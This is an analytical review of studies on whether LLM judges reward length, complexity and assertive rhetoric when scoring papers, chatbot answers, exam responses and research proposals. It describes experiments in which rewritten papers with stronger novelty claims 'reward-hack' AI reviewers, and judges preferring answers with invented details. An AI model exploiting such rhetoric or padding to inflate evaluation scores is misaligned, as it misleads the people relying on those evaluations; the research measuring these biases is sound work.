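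A preference for long words may be separate from a preference for long texts. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Jiabin Zheng, 2026) used 81,850 reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, all written in early 2025 by one family of models with a single prompt. It measured the use of long general-purpose words in abstracts, excluding technical terms. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a machine score 0.080 standard deviations higher for 2018 papers and 0.082 higher for 2025 papers. Among human reviewers, the association fell from 0.142 to −0.015 over the same years. The models' apparent preference is small. It was no larger than the human one for 2018 papers, and the later gap came from a change in how humans scored papers.

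### Rewriting whole papers

An experiment can test whether difficult language itself raises scores. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in opposite directions along six dimensions. They instructed the models not to change the methods, results or limits of the evidence. Five models from 2025 and 2026 then reviewed the originals and the rewrites. The table gives the average change in overall score from the original paper.

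| What the rewrite changed | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.136 | −0.289 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.142 | +0.034 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.017 | +0.006 |

More complex language had practically no effect on scores, with the complex and simple versions of a paper 0.01 points apart on average, compared with 0.59 for emphasis on evidence and 0.54 for assertiveness about novelty. The experiment is a better test of cause than the REF correlations, and it suggests that harder vocabulary does little to raise a paper's score with recent models. However, those models read full machine-learning papers, while the older ChatGPT models in the REF study read only abstracts, drawn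 from every discipline. The experiment also didn't vary length separately.

Emphasising a paper's evidence strongly rather than weakly raised its chance of scoring 6 or more by 13 percentage points. Some of this increase may be deserved, because a paper that points out its main comparisons is easier to assess. Some changes of substance may also have gone undetected, because the rewriters could reorganise text and edit captions, and the automatic checks covered only structural items such as citations and equations.

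The penalty for cautious wording is harder to defend. Li and colleagues found that reviewers took about a third of a point off papers that described the same contribution more modestly. Similarly, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), by Kousha and Thelwall, found that ChatGPT scored REF abstracts with phrases such as "the first evidence" 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale. Researchers with original findings have more reason to use such phrases, so this correlation alone proves little. Li and colleagues' comparison avoids that problem because the work was the same in both versions.

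The reviewers responded differently. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, tended to give lower scores to papers that GPT-5.5 had rewritten, whichever direction the rewrite took. Li and colleagues also told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This stricter prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but widened the gap between strong and weak emphasis on evidence from 0.46 to 0.72.

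## The view that longer text scores higher because it contains more

A longer answer can explain more, cover more cases and give more examples, so a judge that measures merit correctly will often prefer it. If this is why longer text scores higher, adding empty words shouldn't raise a score, and neither should using twice as many words to make the same points. Results from chatbot answers and exam grading largely fit both predictions, at least for stronger judges. However, judges also favour answers with more information even when that information is false.

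### Information mass and desirability

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) contains the most developed version of this view. Hu and colleagues studied win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 chatbot questions. A system's win rate is the share of questions on which a judge prefers its answer to a fixed reference answer. GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote the reference answers, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50% by definition.

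Hu and colleagues propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Its measure is conditional entropy, which rises when a text adds new material but not when it repeats itself.

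To vary desirability, they told GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of trivial digressions, while keeping information mass about the same. All of these won far less than half the time. Tripling an answer's length by pasting it three times also brought the win rate below 50%. This suggests GPT-4 was not simply rewarding word count, but the padding was easy to spot, as it was in the repetitive-list test.

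To vary information mass, the researchers asked GPT-4 for concise answers, for detailed ones, and for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. They also had 25 people who work with language models compare the answers with the same references.

| Answers | Win rate with GPT-4 judging | Win rate with people judging |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% |

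People chose the concise answers even less often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 gave all three kinds of answer win rates three to five points higher than people did, so it showed no stronger preference for length than they did.

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to answer within five ranges of length.

| Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
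| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Each increase in length added less information and raised the win rate less than the one before, until the longest answers did slightly worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which would lower their desirability. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) found a similar peak, at a much shorter length, for computer science ideas written by GPT-4. Ideas of 20 to 40 words scored highest, and both shorter and longer ones scored lower, a pattern that a simple preference for more words would not produce.

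The main weakness of this evidence is that length and information rise together in almost every comparison, so a judge could respond to either and produce nearly the same table. The pasted answers are the clearest exception. Llama-3-70B treated them much as GPT-4 did, but the smaller Llama-3-8B gave them a much higher win rate. Weaker judges may therefore reward length itself even if stronger ones don't.

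More information doesn't always make an answer better. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 wrote more than 500 words, and as a judge it preferred that answer to a much shorter one that people chose. Hu and colleagues accept that length can inflate scores in this way, and they propose comparing answers of similar length.

### Why longer answers can score higher when wordier writers do not

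Exam grading offers a different test, because a judge can check an answer against a list of what it should contain. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) reported an experiment with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against a rubric, which included the official answer if the exam board had published one.

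Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher. The six judges' median rank correlations between length and score ranged from +0.60 to +0.74. These correlations look like a strong length bias, but Sonnet and Luna had almost the same average score (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks), even though Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long (about 520 characters against 230).

Both results can be true. Suppose a question is worth four marks, one for each point an answer should make, and two writers each submit three answers.

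| Points made | Concise writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 100 words | 230 words |
| 3 of 4 | 200 words | 460 words |
| 4 of 4 | 300 words | 690 words |
| Average: 3 of 4 | 200 words | 460 words |

The judge in this example counts points and ignores length, but the rank correlation between length and score across the six answers is still +0.72, because each writer needs more words to make more points. The wordy writer uses 2.3 times as many words to make the same points and scores no higher. Lin explains the exam results the same way: answers that meet more of the rubric's criteria tend to be longer, so length correlates with score even if the judges give credit only for meeting the criteria.

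Luna's results also suggest that length mattered little. Its average score rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort it beat Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long. Sonnet's scores hardly changed with effort, so it was ahead at low effort.

The comparison between writers is only suggestive, because it involves just two models, which differ in more than length. If Sonnet's answers deserved an average of 0.80 and the judges added 0.075 for length, the averages would be the same. Human grading could have ruled this out, but there was none. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) has a similar result with the same limitation. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of smaller models trained for the task, but they didn't score higher.

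Lin's judges also had an official answer to grade against, which a judge of research ideas lacks. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria, then the official answer as well, and measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than between judges. That share was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Without the official answer, scores also rose by an average of 0.074.

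The loss varied by question. The judges separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores fell to about a third of its earlier size. An untested research idea is closer to the second kind. Lin's length comparison covers only grading with the rubric, so it doesn't show how length affects judges' scores when they have nothing to check an answer against.

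### Research plans scored for coverage

In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to score research plans. They had a language model turn each of 200 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, into a short idea and a list of yes-or-no questions about what a sound plan for that idea should include. For a paper about attacks that get past a chatbot's safety limits, one question was whether the plan defined a way to measure how useful the chatbot's answers were after a successful attack.

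Other models then wrote plans from the ideas alone. The judge, o4-mini, was told to answer yes only if a plan addressed the point clearly and explicitly. A plan's score was the share of questions answered yes, averaged over five sections. On a sample of 30 plans, the judge agreed with human graders on about 90% of the questions.

With a simple prompt and no special limit on length, GPT-5 scored 62.0%, o4-mini 45.7% and GPT-4.1 34.9%. Huang and colleagues tested whether length explained such differences. When they restricted length, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini wrote shorter plans but still scored highest. When they allowed longer plans, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 wrote more and scored higher, but neither caught up with GPT-5.

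Length therefore helped the weaker models but did not explain GPT-5's advantage. This is expected if the judge rewards content, since a model with more space can cover more of the rubric, but only if it can identify what to include. Vague padding should add little to the score, because the judge scores specific items.

The scoring method favours longer plans. A plan gains a point for each item it covers and loses nothing for irrelevant or unwise additions, so a model could raise its score by listing every plausible dataset and comparison. The judge's mistakes may add to this advantage, because it wrongly marked items as covered more often than it wrongly marked them as missing, and a longer plan has more passages that it could mistake for a match. Coverage shows only that a plan resembles good research on the topic, not that its method would work.

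### Informative answers that are wrong

The strongest objection to this view is that a judge may reward information without checking whether it is true. Zou and colleagues found this in models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly stated that the image doesn't show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed that it was written on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when given the question directly, answered that the name could not be determined.

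Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. By their definition, an answer is more informative the more it offers on top of a bare reply, such as reasons, background, extra facts or an example. They had GPT-4o read each pair of answers, without the image, and decide which was more informative. They then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one.

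As a judge, GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a difference of 59 percentage points. Its length gap on the same test set was 32.9 points. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness gap fell from 59 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most of the bias remained.

The test set had hidden much of this problem. The less informative answer was the better one in only 32% of pairs, and several judges had an overall accuracy above 65%. When Zou and colleagues discarded pairs until that share was 50%, accuracy fell to around 55%, only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o's figures show why:

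- With 32% of such pairs: 0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% = 66.4%
- With 50% of such pairs: 0.50 × 85.3% + 0.50 × 26.3% = 55.8%

GPT-4o's accuracy fell on the second set because that set contained more of the pairs it usually got wrong, not because it got worse at judging either kind of pair. On the original set, a rule that always chose the more informative answer would have been right 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Neither mix of pairs is right for every purpose, but a judge that can't beat this rule adds little by looking at the image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point.

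The 59-point difference probably overstates GPT-4o's bias, because GPT-4o also labelled which answers were more informative. Its criteria were helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, which overlap with those in an ordinary judging prompt. Some of the difference may therefore come from GPT-4o repeating its earlier labels. Such repetition can't explain the large differences for Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

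GPT-4o could evidently detect some errors that it overlooked when asked only to choose between answers. Zou and colleagues had the judges first correct both answers against the image and merge the corrections into a single reference, then judge the original answers against it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still less than half, when the less informative answer was better, and from 85.3% to 90.1% when the more informative one was.

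These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues. An invented park name adds to an answer's information mass because entropy measures how much new material a text contains, not whether that material is true. So evidence that longer answers score higher because they contain more information doesn't show that they deserve the higher scores.

### Length as a route for content or a substitute for checking it

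Longer text can raise a score in two ways. The judge may assess the added content and find it good, in which case the higher score is deserved. Or the judge may treat length and detail as signs of quality and give credit without assessing the content. Both produce the same scores when longer texts are better, but different scores when the added material is wrong.

The invented system from earlier answers only if at least four of five attempts agree. Suppose one longer proposal adds that the researchers will choose the required level of agreement on 500 separate questions and then report results on a new set. Another adds that they will choose it on the same questions they use to report results. The additions are about equally long and specific, but the first is good practice and the second would make the system look better than it is. A judge that assesses content should raise the first proposal's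 score and lower the second's, while a judge that relies on detail as a sign of quality will raise both.

Padding a text can't fully test whether a judge rewards length regardless of merit, because the judge may ignore repetition and still reward false or harmful detail. Tests need additions that are specific and wrong. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* comes close by pairing a one-line correct answer with a long, incorrect chain of reasoning. But the pairs come from questions on which every model tested failed to reason correctly, so a judge may choose the long answer because it can't find the mistake.

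The same difficulty is common with research ideas. A judge can recognise a flawed evaluation from the text, but it often cannot tell whether an extra component will help.

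## The view that the bias is now small or depends on the judge

Four studies from 2026 tested recent judges for length bias. They variously reported almost no effect, a strong preference for padding in some judges, and a penalty for padding in every current language model tested. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

### Almost no correlation in 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released by ten developers between April 2024 and March 2026. The judges compared 2,391 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a test set that includes verdicts by human experts. Norman and colleagues defined verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean that verdicts followed length perfectly, and 0 would mean that the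 two had no linear relation.

The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 18 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023. They warn against generalising, because they used a single judging prompt and disabled or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it.

This correlation, like the rate at which a judge picks the longer text, means little without a baseline, which here is the correlation between length and the experts' own verdicts. A value near zero therefore doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased. These judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, excluding ties, so their verdicts should reflect most of any link between length and expert preference.

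The 21 judges' correlations are also surprisingly close together, ranging from 0.0004 to 0.0103. With 2,391 pairs, random variation alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, so the values should be more spread out even if every judge ignored length. The judges all saw the same pairs, which would make their errors partly coincide, but the narrow range could still mean that the calculation didn't capture a preference for length as intended.

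### The same judges with padded answers

*Judging the Judges* tested five of the same models on 50 pairs made of an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The expansions added elaboration but no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is

share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer − share in which it prefers the shorter

A judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1, and one that always called a tie would score 0.

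| Judge | Correlation on ordinary answers (Norman and colleagues) | Score on padded answers (*Judging the Judges*) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two measures rank the judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five, yet it showed the strongest preference for the shorter answer when the longer one was padded. So a low correlation on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will avoid favouring padded ones.

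Llama's score means it preferred the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's score means it preferred the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. If a judge with no preference never called a tie, chance would typically move its score by about 0.14 in either direction, so this test doesn't establish that Claude prefers shorter answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions, which may have led the two Gemini judges to favor them, although Llama favored them even more.

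The same study included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. Claude and GPT-4o had not rewarded padding, and this result shows that they were not simply favoring short answers. The result is less informative for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass.

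A judge that resists padding can still be influenced by other aspects of presentation. On pairs with the same content, Claude scored +0.68 for preferring text with headings and lists to plain prose.

### Padding the better answer

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two older judges and five current ones on 500 maths and science questions. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers of similar length, one clearer and more coherent than the other, and then padded one of them with redundant sentences.

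The existing version of this test, called "verbosity", pads the worse answer, so it detects judges that favor padding. A judge that penalizes padding looks robust on it and may even appear more accurate, because padding leads that judge into mistakes only when the better answer is padded. Lukassen and colleagues added "verbosity (on better)", which pads the better answer and can reveal those mistakes.

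One question asks for the price of a pen. The clear answer takes 41 words to work out that it costs $1, and the padded version takes 79, partly because it describes the same subtraction twice. The competing answer is also correct but full of slang. A judge counts as having changed its verdict if it prefers the clear answer to the slangy one but prefers the slangy one to the padded version.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice. Their measure is

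excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

They call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 verdicts per 100.

| Judge | Accuracy before padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Excess per 100, better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% | 7 |
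| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% | 17 |

All five current judges crossed the threshold when the better answer was padded, but none did when the worse answer was padded, where the excess was between 0 and 3. These judges are therefore biased against length. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, padding helped whichever answer received it.

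Some of these changed verdicts may be correct. The better answer's main advantage was clarity, and the instructions for writing it asked for concise language. Adding redundant sentences removes some of that advantage, so the test doesn't fully hold merit fixed. The judges' verdicts also tended to change on the same pairs. One current judge switched on 46% of the prompts where another did, and on 10% of the rest. That would happen if some padded answers had become worse, but also if the judges shared a tendency to penalize redundancy. Having people judge the padded pairs could have separated these explanations, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't do this.

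### Whole research proposals

*Distill, Debate, Discover* compared complete proposals from four systems on 100 topics in language processing. One was InsightAgents, which the paper introduced and in which several copies of a language model debate a research idea. Proposals averaged 931 words for AI Scientist-v2, 1,297 for InsightAgents, 2,175 for Chain of Ideas and 3,274 for ResearchAgent. Two judges compared the proposals in pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons that the longer proposal won, leaving out ties.

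| Criterion | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| Significance | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| Feasibility | 21.1% | 22.5% |
| Clarity | 31.4% | 18.1% |
| Expected effectiveness | 42.4% | 36.7% |

A second version of InsightAgents, which drew on a fixed collection of papers, produced similar figures, with a maximum of 46.5%. Differences between the systems that wrote the proposals could account for almost all of the judges' apparent preference for shorter ones, because the systems differed in both length and quality. Both judges rated InsightAgents highest on average, followed by AI Scientist-v2, ResearchAgent and Chain of Ideas. The higher-rated system wrote longer proposals in only two of the six possible pairings, so a judge that ignored length and always chose the higher-rated system would pick the longer proposal about 33% of the time. Averaged over the five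 criteria, the actual rates were 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The comparison between the two strongest systems also gives no sign of a penalty for length. InsightAgents wrote proposals about 39% longer than those of AI Scientist-v2, and its average score against them was 70.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge and 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, counting ties as half a win. Across topics, InsightAgents did slightly better where its proposal was longer relative to its rival's, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.18. These associations are weak and based on 100 topics.

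In every comparison, the prompt told both judges that length is not evidence of quality and that they should choose the idea that is "straight-to-the-point" over an unnecessarily verbose one. A judge that followed this instruction would favour the shorter of two equally good proposals, so the results don't show how either judge would have treated length without the prompt's guidance.

The judges' scores also differed. On clarity, GPT-5.6 Sol gave InsightAgents a score of 77% against the shorter proposals of AI Scientist-v2, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 34%. The judges read the same texts with the same instructions, so a developer could reach the opposite conclusion about which system writes more clearly by switching judges.

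### When complexity costs points

Longer proposals did worst overall on feasibility, and the judges' explanations suggest a reason other than word count. InsightAgents lost to AI Scientist-v2 on feasibility in 148 of 200 comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol and 161 of 200 with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers ran a keyword search on 270 of the explanations for these losses.

| Mentioned about the InsightAgents proposal | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
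|---|---|---|
| Work by human annotators or study participants | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Several separate parts | 38.6% | 49.7% |
| Formal checks, such as audits | 28.3% | 48.3% |
| Computing or training scale | 9.4% | 5.6% |

More than 80% of the explanations mentioned simple or standard resources when describing the winning proposal. Only one called the InsightAgents proposal infeasible, impossible or impractical. The judges apparently considered the longer proposals harder to carry out but not infeasible.

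A keyword match doesn't show that the judge was criticizing the feature, so the researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 read and classify the judges' explanations. It found at least one obstacle cited against InsightAgents in all 309 losses. The most common group of obstacles, cited in 76.1% of cases, was scale, access to data or the work of integrating many subsystems. This classification covers only the reasons the judges gave, which may differ from what determined their verdicts.

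If the judges did mark proposals down for these reasons, they weren't necessarily biased, because the prompt asked them to compare essential resources and unresolved dependencies, and a study with many subsystems and paid annotators is harder to run. Two human researchers who ranked proposals on ten topics also put AI Scientist-v2 slightly ahead on feasibility. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of judges and experts, the judges similarly chose the longer proposal least often on feasibility.

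A proposal can still gain on other criteria. InsightAgents scored 89% and 93% on novelty against AI Scientist-v2 with the same two judges. In a smaller test on 30 topics, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the full system with one version without its summaries of past research and one without its literature search. Their proposals had 8.6 and 7.5 experimental components on average, compared with 9.1 for the full system. Against the full system, these versions scored 55.0% and 51.7% on feasibility but 41.7% and 43.3% on novelty.

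These differences are small for 30 topics, and the versions differed in more than the number of components. They still suggest that the effect of complexity on a proposal's total score depends on the weight given to each criterion. A filter that ranks mainly by novelty could favour elaborate proposals even if the same judge gives them lower feasibility scores.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Pairs | Measure | Instruction about length |
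|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Ordinary answers of differing quality | Correlation of length difference with verdict | One fixed judging prompt |
| *Judging the Judges* | An answer and its padded version | Net preference for the longer | Minimal prompt |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Proposals from different systems | Share of wins for the longer | Ignore length and prefer the direct proposal |
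| Lukassen and colleagues | A clear and a less clear answer, one of them padded | Verdicts changed by padding, beyond chance | Ignore length |

The same judge can produce very different results in these tests. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10 and takes off half a point for padding. When an answer competes with its own padded version, the padded version always loses, and *Judging the Judges* would score the judge at −1. When one answer scores two points higher than another before any padding, the penalty never changes the verdict, so Lukassen and colleagues would measure an excess of zero. When the lead is a quarter of a point, padding reverses the verdict only if it is added to the better answer. In ordinary answers, where much of the extra length may be useful content, the penalty might not show up in a correlation.

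*Judging the Judges* can therefore detect a mild preference, while the test by Lukassen and colleagues detects only one strong enough to overturn a verdict. This makes the test's results for current judges more striking. The judges initially chose the better answer at least 94% of the time, and redundant sentences still reversed a substantial number of those verdicts.

Thresholds affect the conclusions too. GPT-4o's excess of 4 per 100 was statistically distinguishable from zero, but its confidence interval ran from 2 to 6, so it doesn't count as a bias under the rule of 5. The results agree for GPT-4o, the only model in both padding tests, since *Judging the Judges* also describes it as essentially neutral, based on a score close to zero.

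The prompts could explain part of the remaining difference. *Judging the Judges* obtained its figures with a minimal prompt, whereas Lukassen and colleagues told every judge not to let length influence it. Current models may overcorrect in response to that instruction and penalize padding. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding when given the same instruction, so the instruction alone doesn't produce the penalty.

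### What has changed in newer judges

The best evidence of change over time comes from Lukassen and colleagues, because all their judges read the same answers with the same prompt. On maths and science questions where both answers were correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded redundant sentences, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and the five current models penalised them.

It is harder to say whether particular model families have changed direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred padded answers in *Judging the Judges*, while Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised them in the later study, but the two studies used different answers and prompts. Claude models leaned towards the unpadded answer in both studies, although the evidence for Claude Sonnet 4 is weak.

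Further training can also change how padding affects a model's verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are adapted versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Beyond the changes expected by chance, padding the better answer changed 2 in 100 verdicts for Perplexity Decider and 6 in 100 for Clef, compared with 10 in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

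A third, Clef Flash, still rewarded padding. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 97% when the better one was. A developer who replaced a current language model with Clef Flash to save money would therefore bring back the older form of the bias.

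## The view that a judge can favour complexity and still reject complicated failures

A judge that screens research ideas can lean towards complicated ones and still be useful, as long as it turns down most of the complicated ideas that don't work. In two studies, models trained on the results of past experiments could often do this, in some cases with little sign of length bias. In a different kind of test, models without this training approved most of the weak proposals they read.

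Judges need this ability because complexity alone can be a poor guide to merit. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared theories by people and by AI systems. The more complex AI theories got higher quality ratings but did not predict results more accurately. This lack of improvement in accuracy held for all four measures of complexity, including word count.

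### Pairs of ideas with known results

Wen and colleagues built their test from the results tables of published AI papers. Each example has a research goal, descriptions of two ideas and the benchmarks used to compare them. For instance, the ideas might be two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety limits, and the judge has to predict which one succeeds more often.

Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, because experiments in different papers may use different settings. The better idea is the one that won on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped tied pairs and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks, so the test is somewhat cleaner than real screening. They kept 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in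 the fourth.

Papers usually describe their own method in detail and its competitors briefly, and they tend to report that their own method won. If the test had copied those descriptions, a judge could have scored well by choosing the longer one. Wen and colleagues therefore looked up the paper that introduced each competing idea and had a language model summarise the idea from there, leaving out any results.

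Their system searches for related papers, summarises them and passes the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the 6,000 pairs. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff in June 2024, and the search covers only earlier papers, so the system couldn't look up or remember the result. It was right on 77.0% of the test pairs under the order-swap rule. It also beat a panel of human experts on a sample of 45 pairs, by 64.4% to 48.9%.

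Without training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same search tool. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but it is a little better, because the order-swap rule counts an answer only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%. To score 50%, it would have to guess once and keep the same guess when the order changed.

### The length test

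Wen and colleagues compared the system's accuracy on three groups of test pairs: those in which the longer idea won, those in which the shorter idea won, and those in which the ideas were equally long. They give the accuracies only in a chart, but they report a "slight bias" towards longer ideas and conclude that the system can still identify ideas that are complicated but ineffective.

That conclusion treats length and complexity as the same thing. In the earlier example of a system that asks a model each question five times, the padded description of the simple idea is about as long as the description of the version with more components. If experiments favoured the simple idea, the pair would count as a length tie, not as one where the shorter proposal wins, even though one idea is much more complicated than the other.

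The descriptions also follow a standard format, so their lengths probably vary less than those of real proposals, and nobody wrote them to impress a judge. The test therefore shows little about how the system would respond to an author who padded a proposal on purpose.

The one manipulation Wen and colleagues tried was adding the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. They found that the system was robust to this change. Padding those descriptions would have tested length bias more directly than sorting the pairs did.

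### Tests written by a language model

Wen and colleagues used a language model to propose biases they hadn't thought of. They showed it five pairs of ideas at a time, with the ideas their system preferred in one group and those it rejected in the other, and asked how the groups differed. They did this 500 times, getting one hypothesis each time. One was that the system prefers ideas with more advanced mathematics.

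For each hypothesis, a language model then decided whether the winning idea in each test pair had more of the feature than the losing one. Wen and colleagues kept the 289 hypotheses for which the answer was yes in 25% to 75% of pairs. They flagged 34 of these because the system's accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the winner did not have more of the feature.

| Feature | Accuracy when the winner has more of it | Accuracy when it does not | Difference in points |
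|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 289 | 81.3% | 68.5% | 12.8 |
| Average of the 34 flagged | 82.1% | 61.3% | 20.8 |
| Advanced mathematics | 79.7% | 73.8% | 5.9 |
| More detailed description | 77.9% | 70.6% | 7.3 |
| New conceptual frameworks | 81.6% | 61.2% | 20.4 |
| Focus on a specific domain, with detailed mechanisms | 80.6% | 62.0% | 18.6 |

Mathematics made less than half as much difference as the average feature. Detailed description, the feature closest to length, also made less difference than average. But Wen and colleagues name complexity in general and specialisation as two typical flagged features. They report that the system was right just over 61% of the time when the winning idea was not the more complex one.

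The system therefore seems to favour elaborate or specialised ideas more than equations or long descriptions. If it had relied on complexity alone, it would have misjudged every pair in which the simpler idea won. It judged most of them correctly, which is the best evidence that a judge can favour complexity and still reject complicated failures. But in nearly four out of ten of these pairs, it chose the wrong idea or changed its verdict when the order of the ideas changed, so this preference noticeably reduces its accuracy if simple ideas often win.

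Some of that lean toward complexity may be justified. If complex ideas win more often than simple ones, a good forecaster will favour them, and will therefore make more mistakes when the simpler idea wins. Wen and colleagues similarly call the bias potentially justifiable. The differences in the table thus combine useful knowledge about which ideas tend to work with any bias toward complexity among ideas of equal merit.

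The way the language model sorted the pairs may also make the differences look too small. It answered yes or no to whether the winner had more of a feature, so a "no" could mean that the loser had more of it or that the two ideas were alike. When they were alike, the feature would give the system no reason to favour either idea, which would raise its accuracy on the "no" group.

Wen and colleagues give another argument that the system does not depend on shortcuts. They trained the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same pairs, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. That model should have been able to learn a rule as simple as "choose the longer idea", so such a rule can't account for most of the system's 77% accuracy. It could still account for a few points, and Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out some reliance on irrelevant features.

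They also tested the system on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' experiments, pairing each new idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always picking the new idea, or always picking the existing method, might also have scored above 50%. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the system's skill extends to unpublished ideas.

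### A small model trained on leaderboard results

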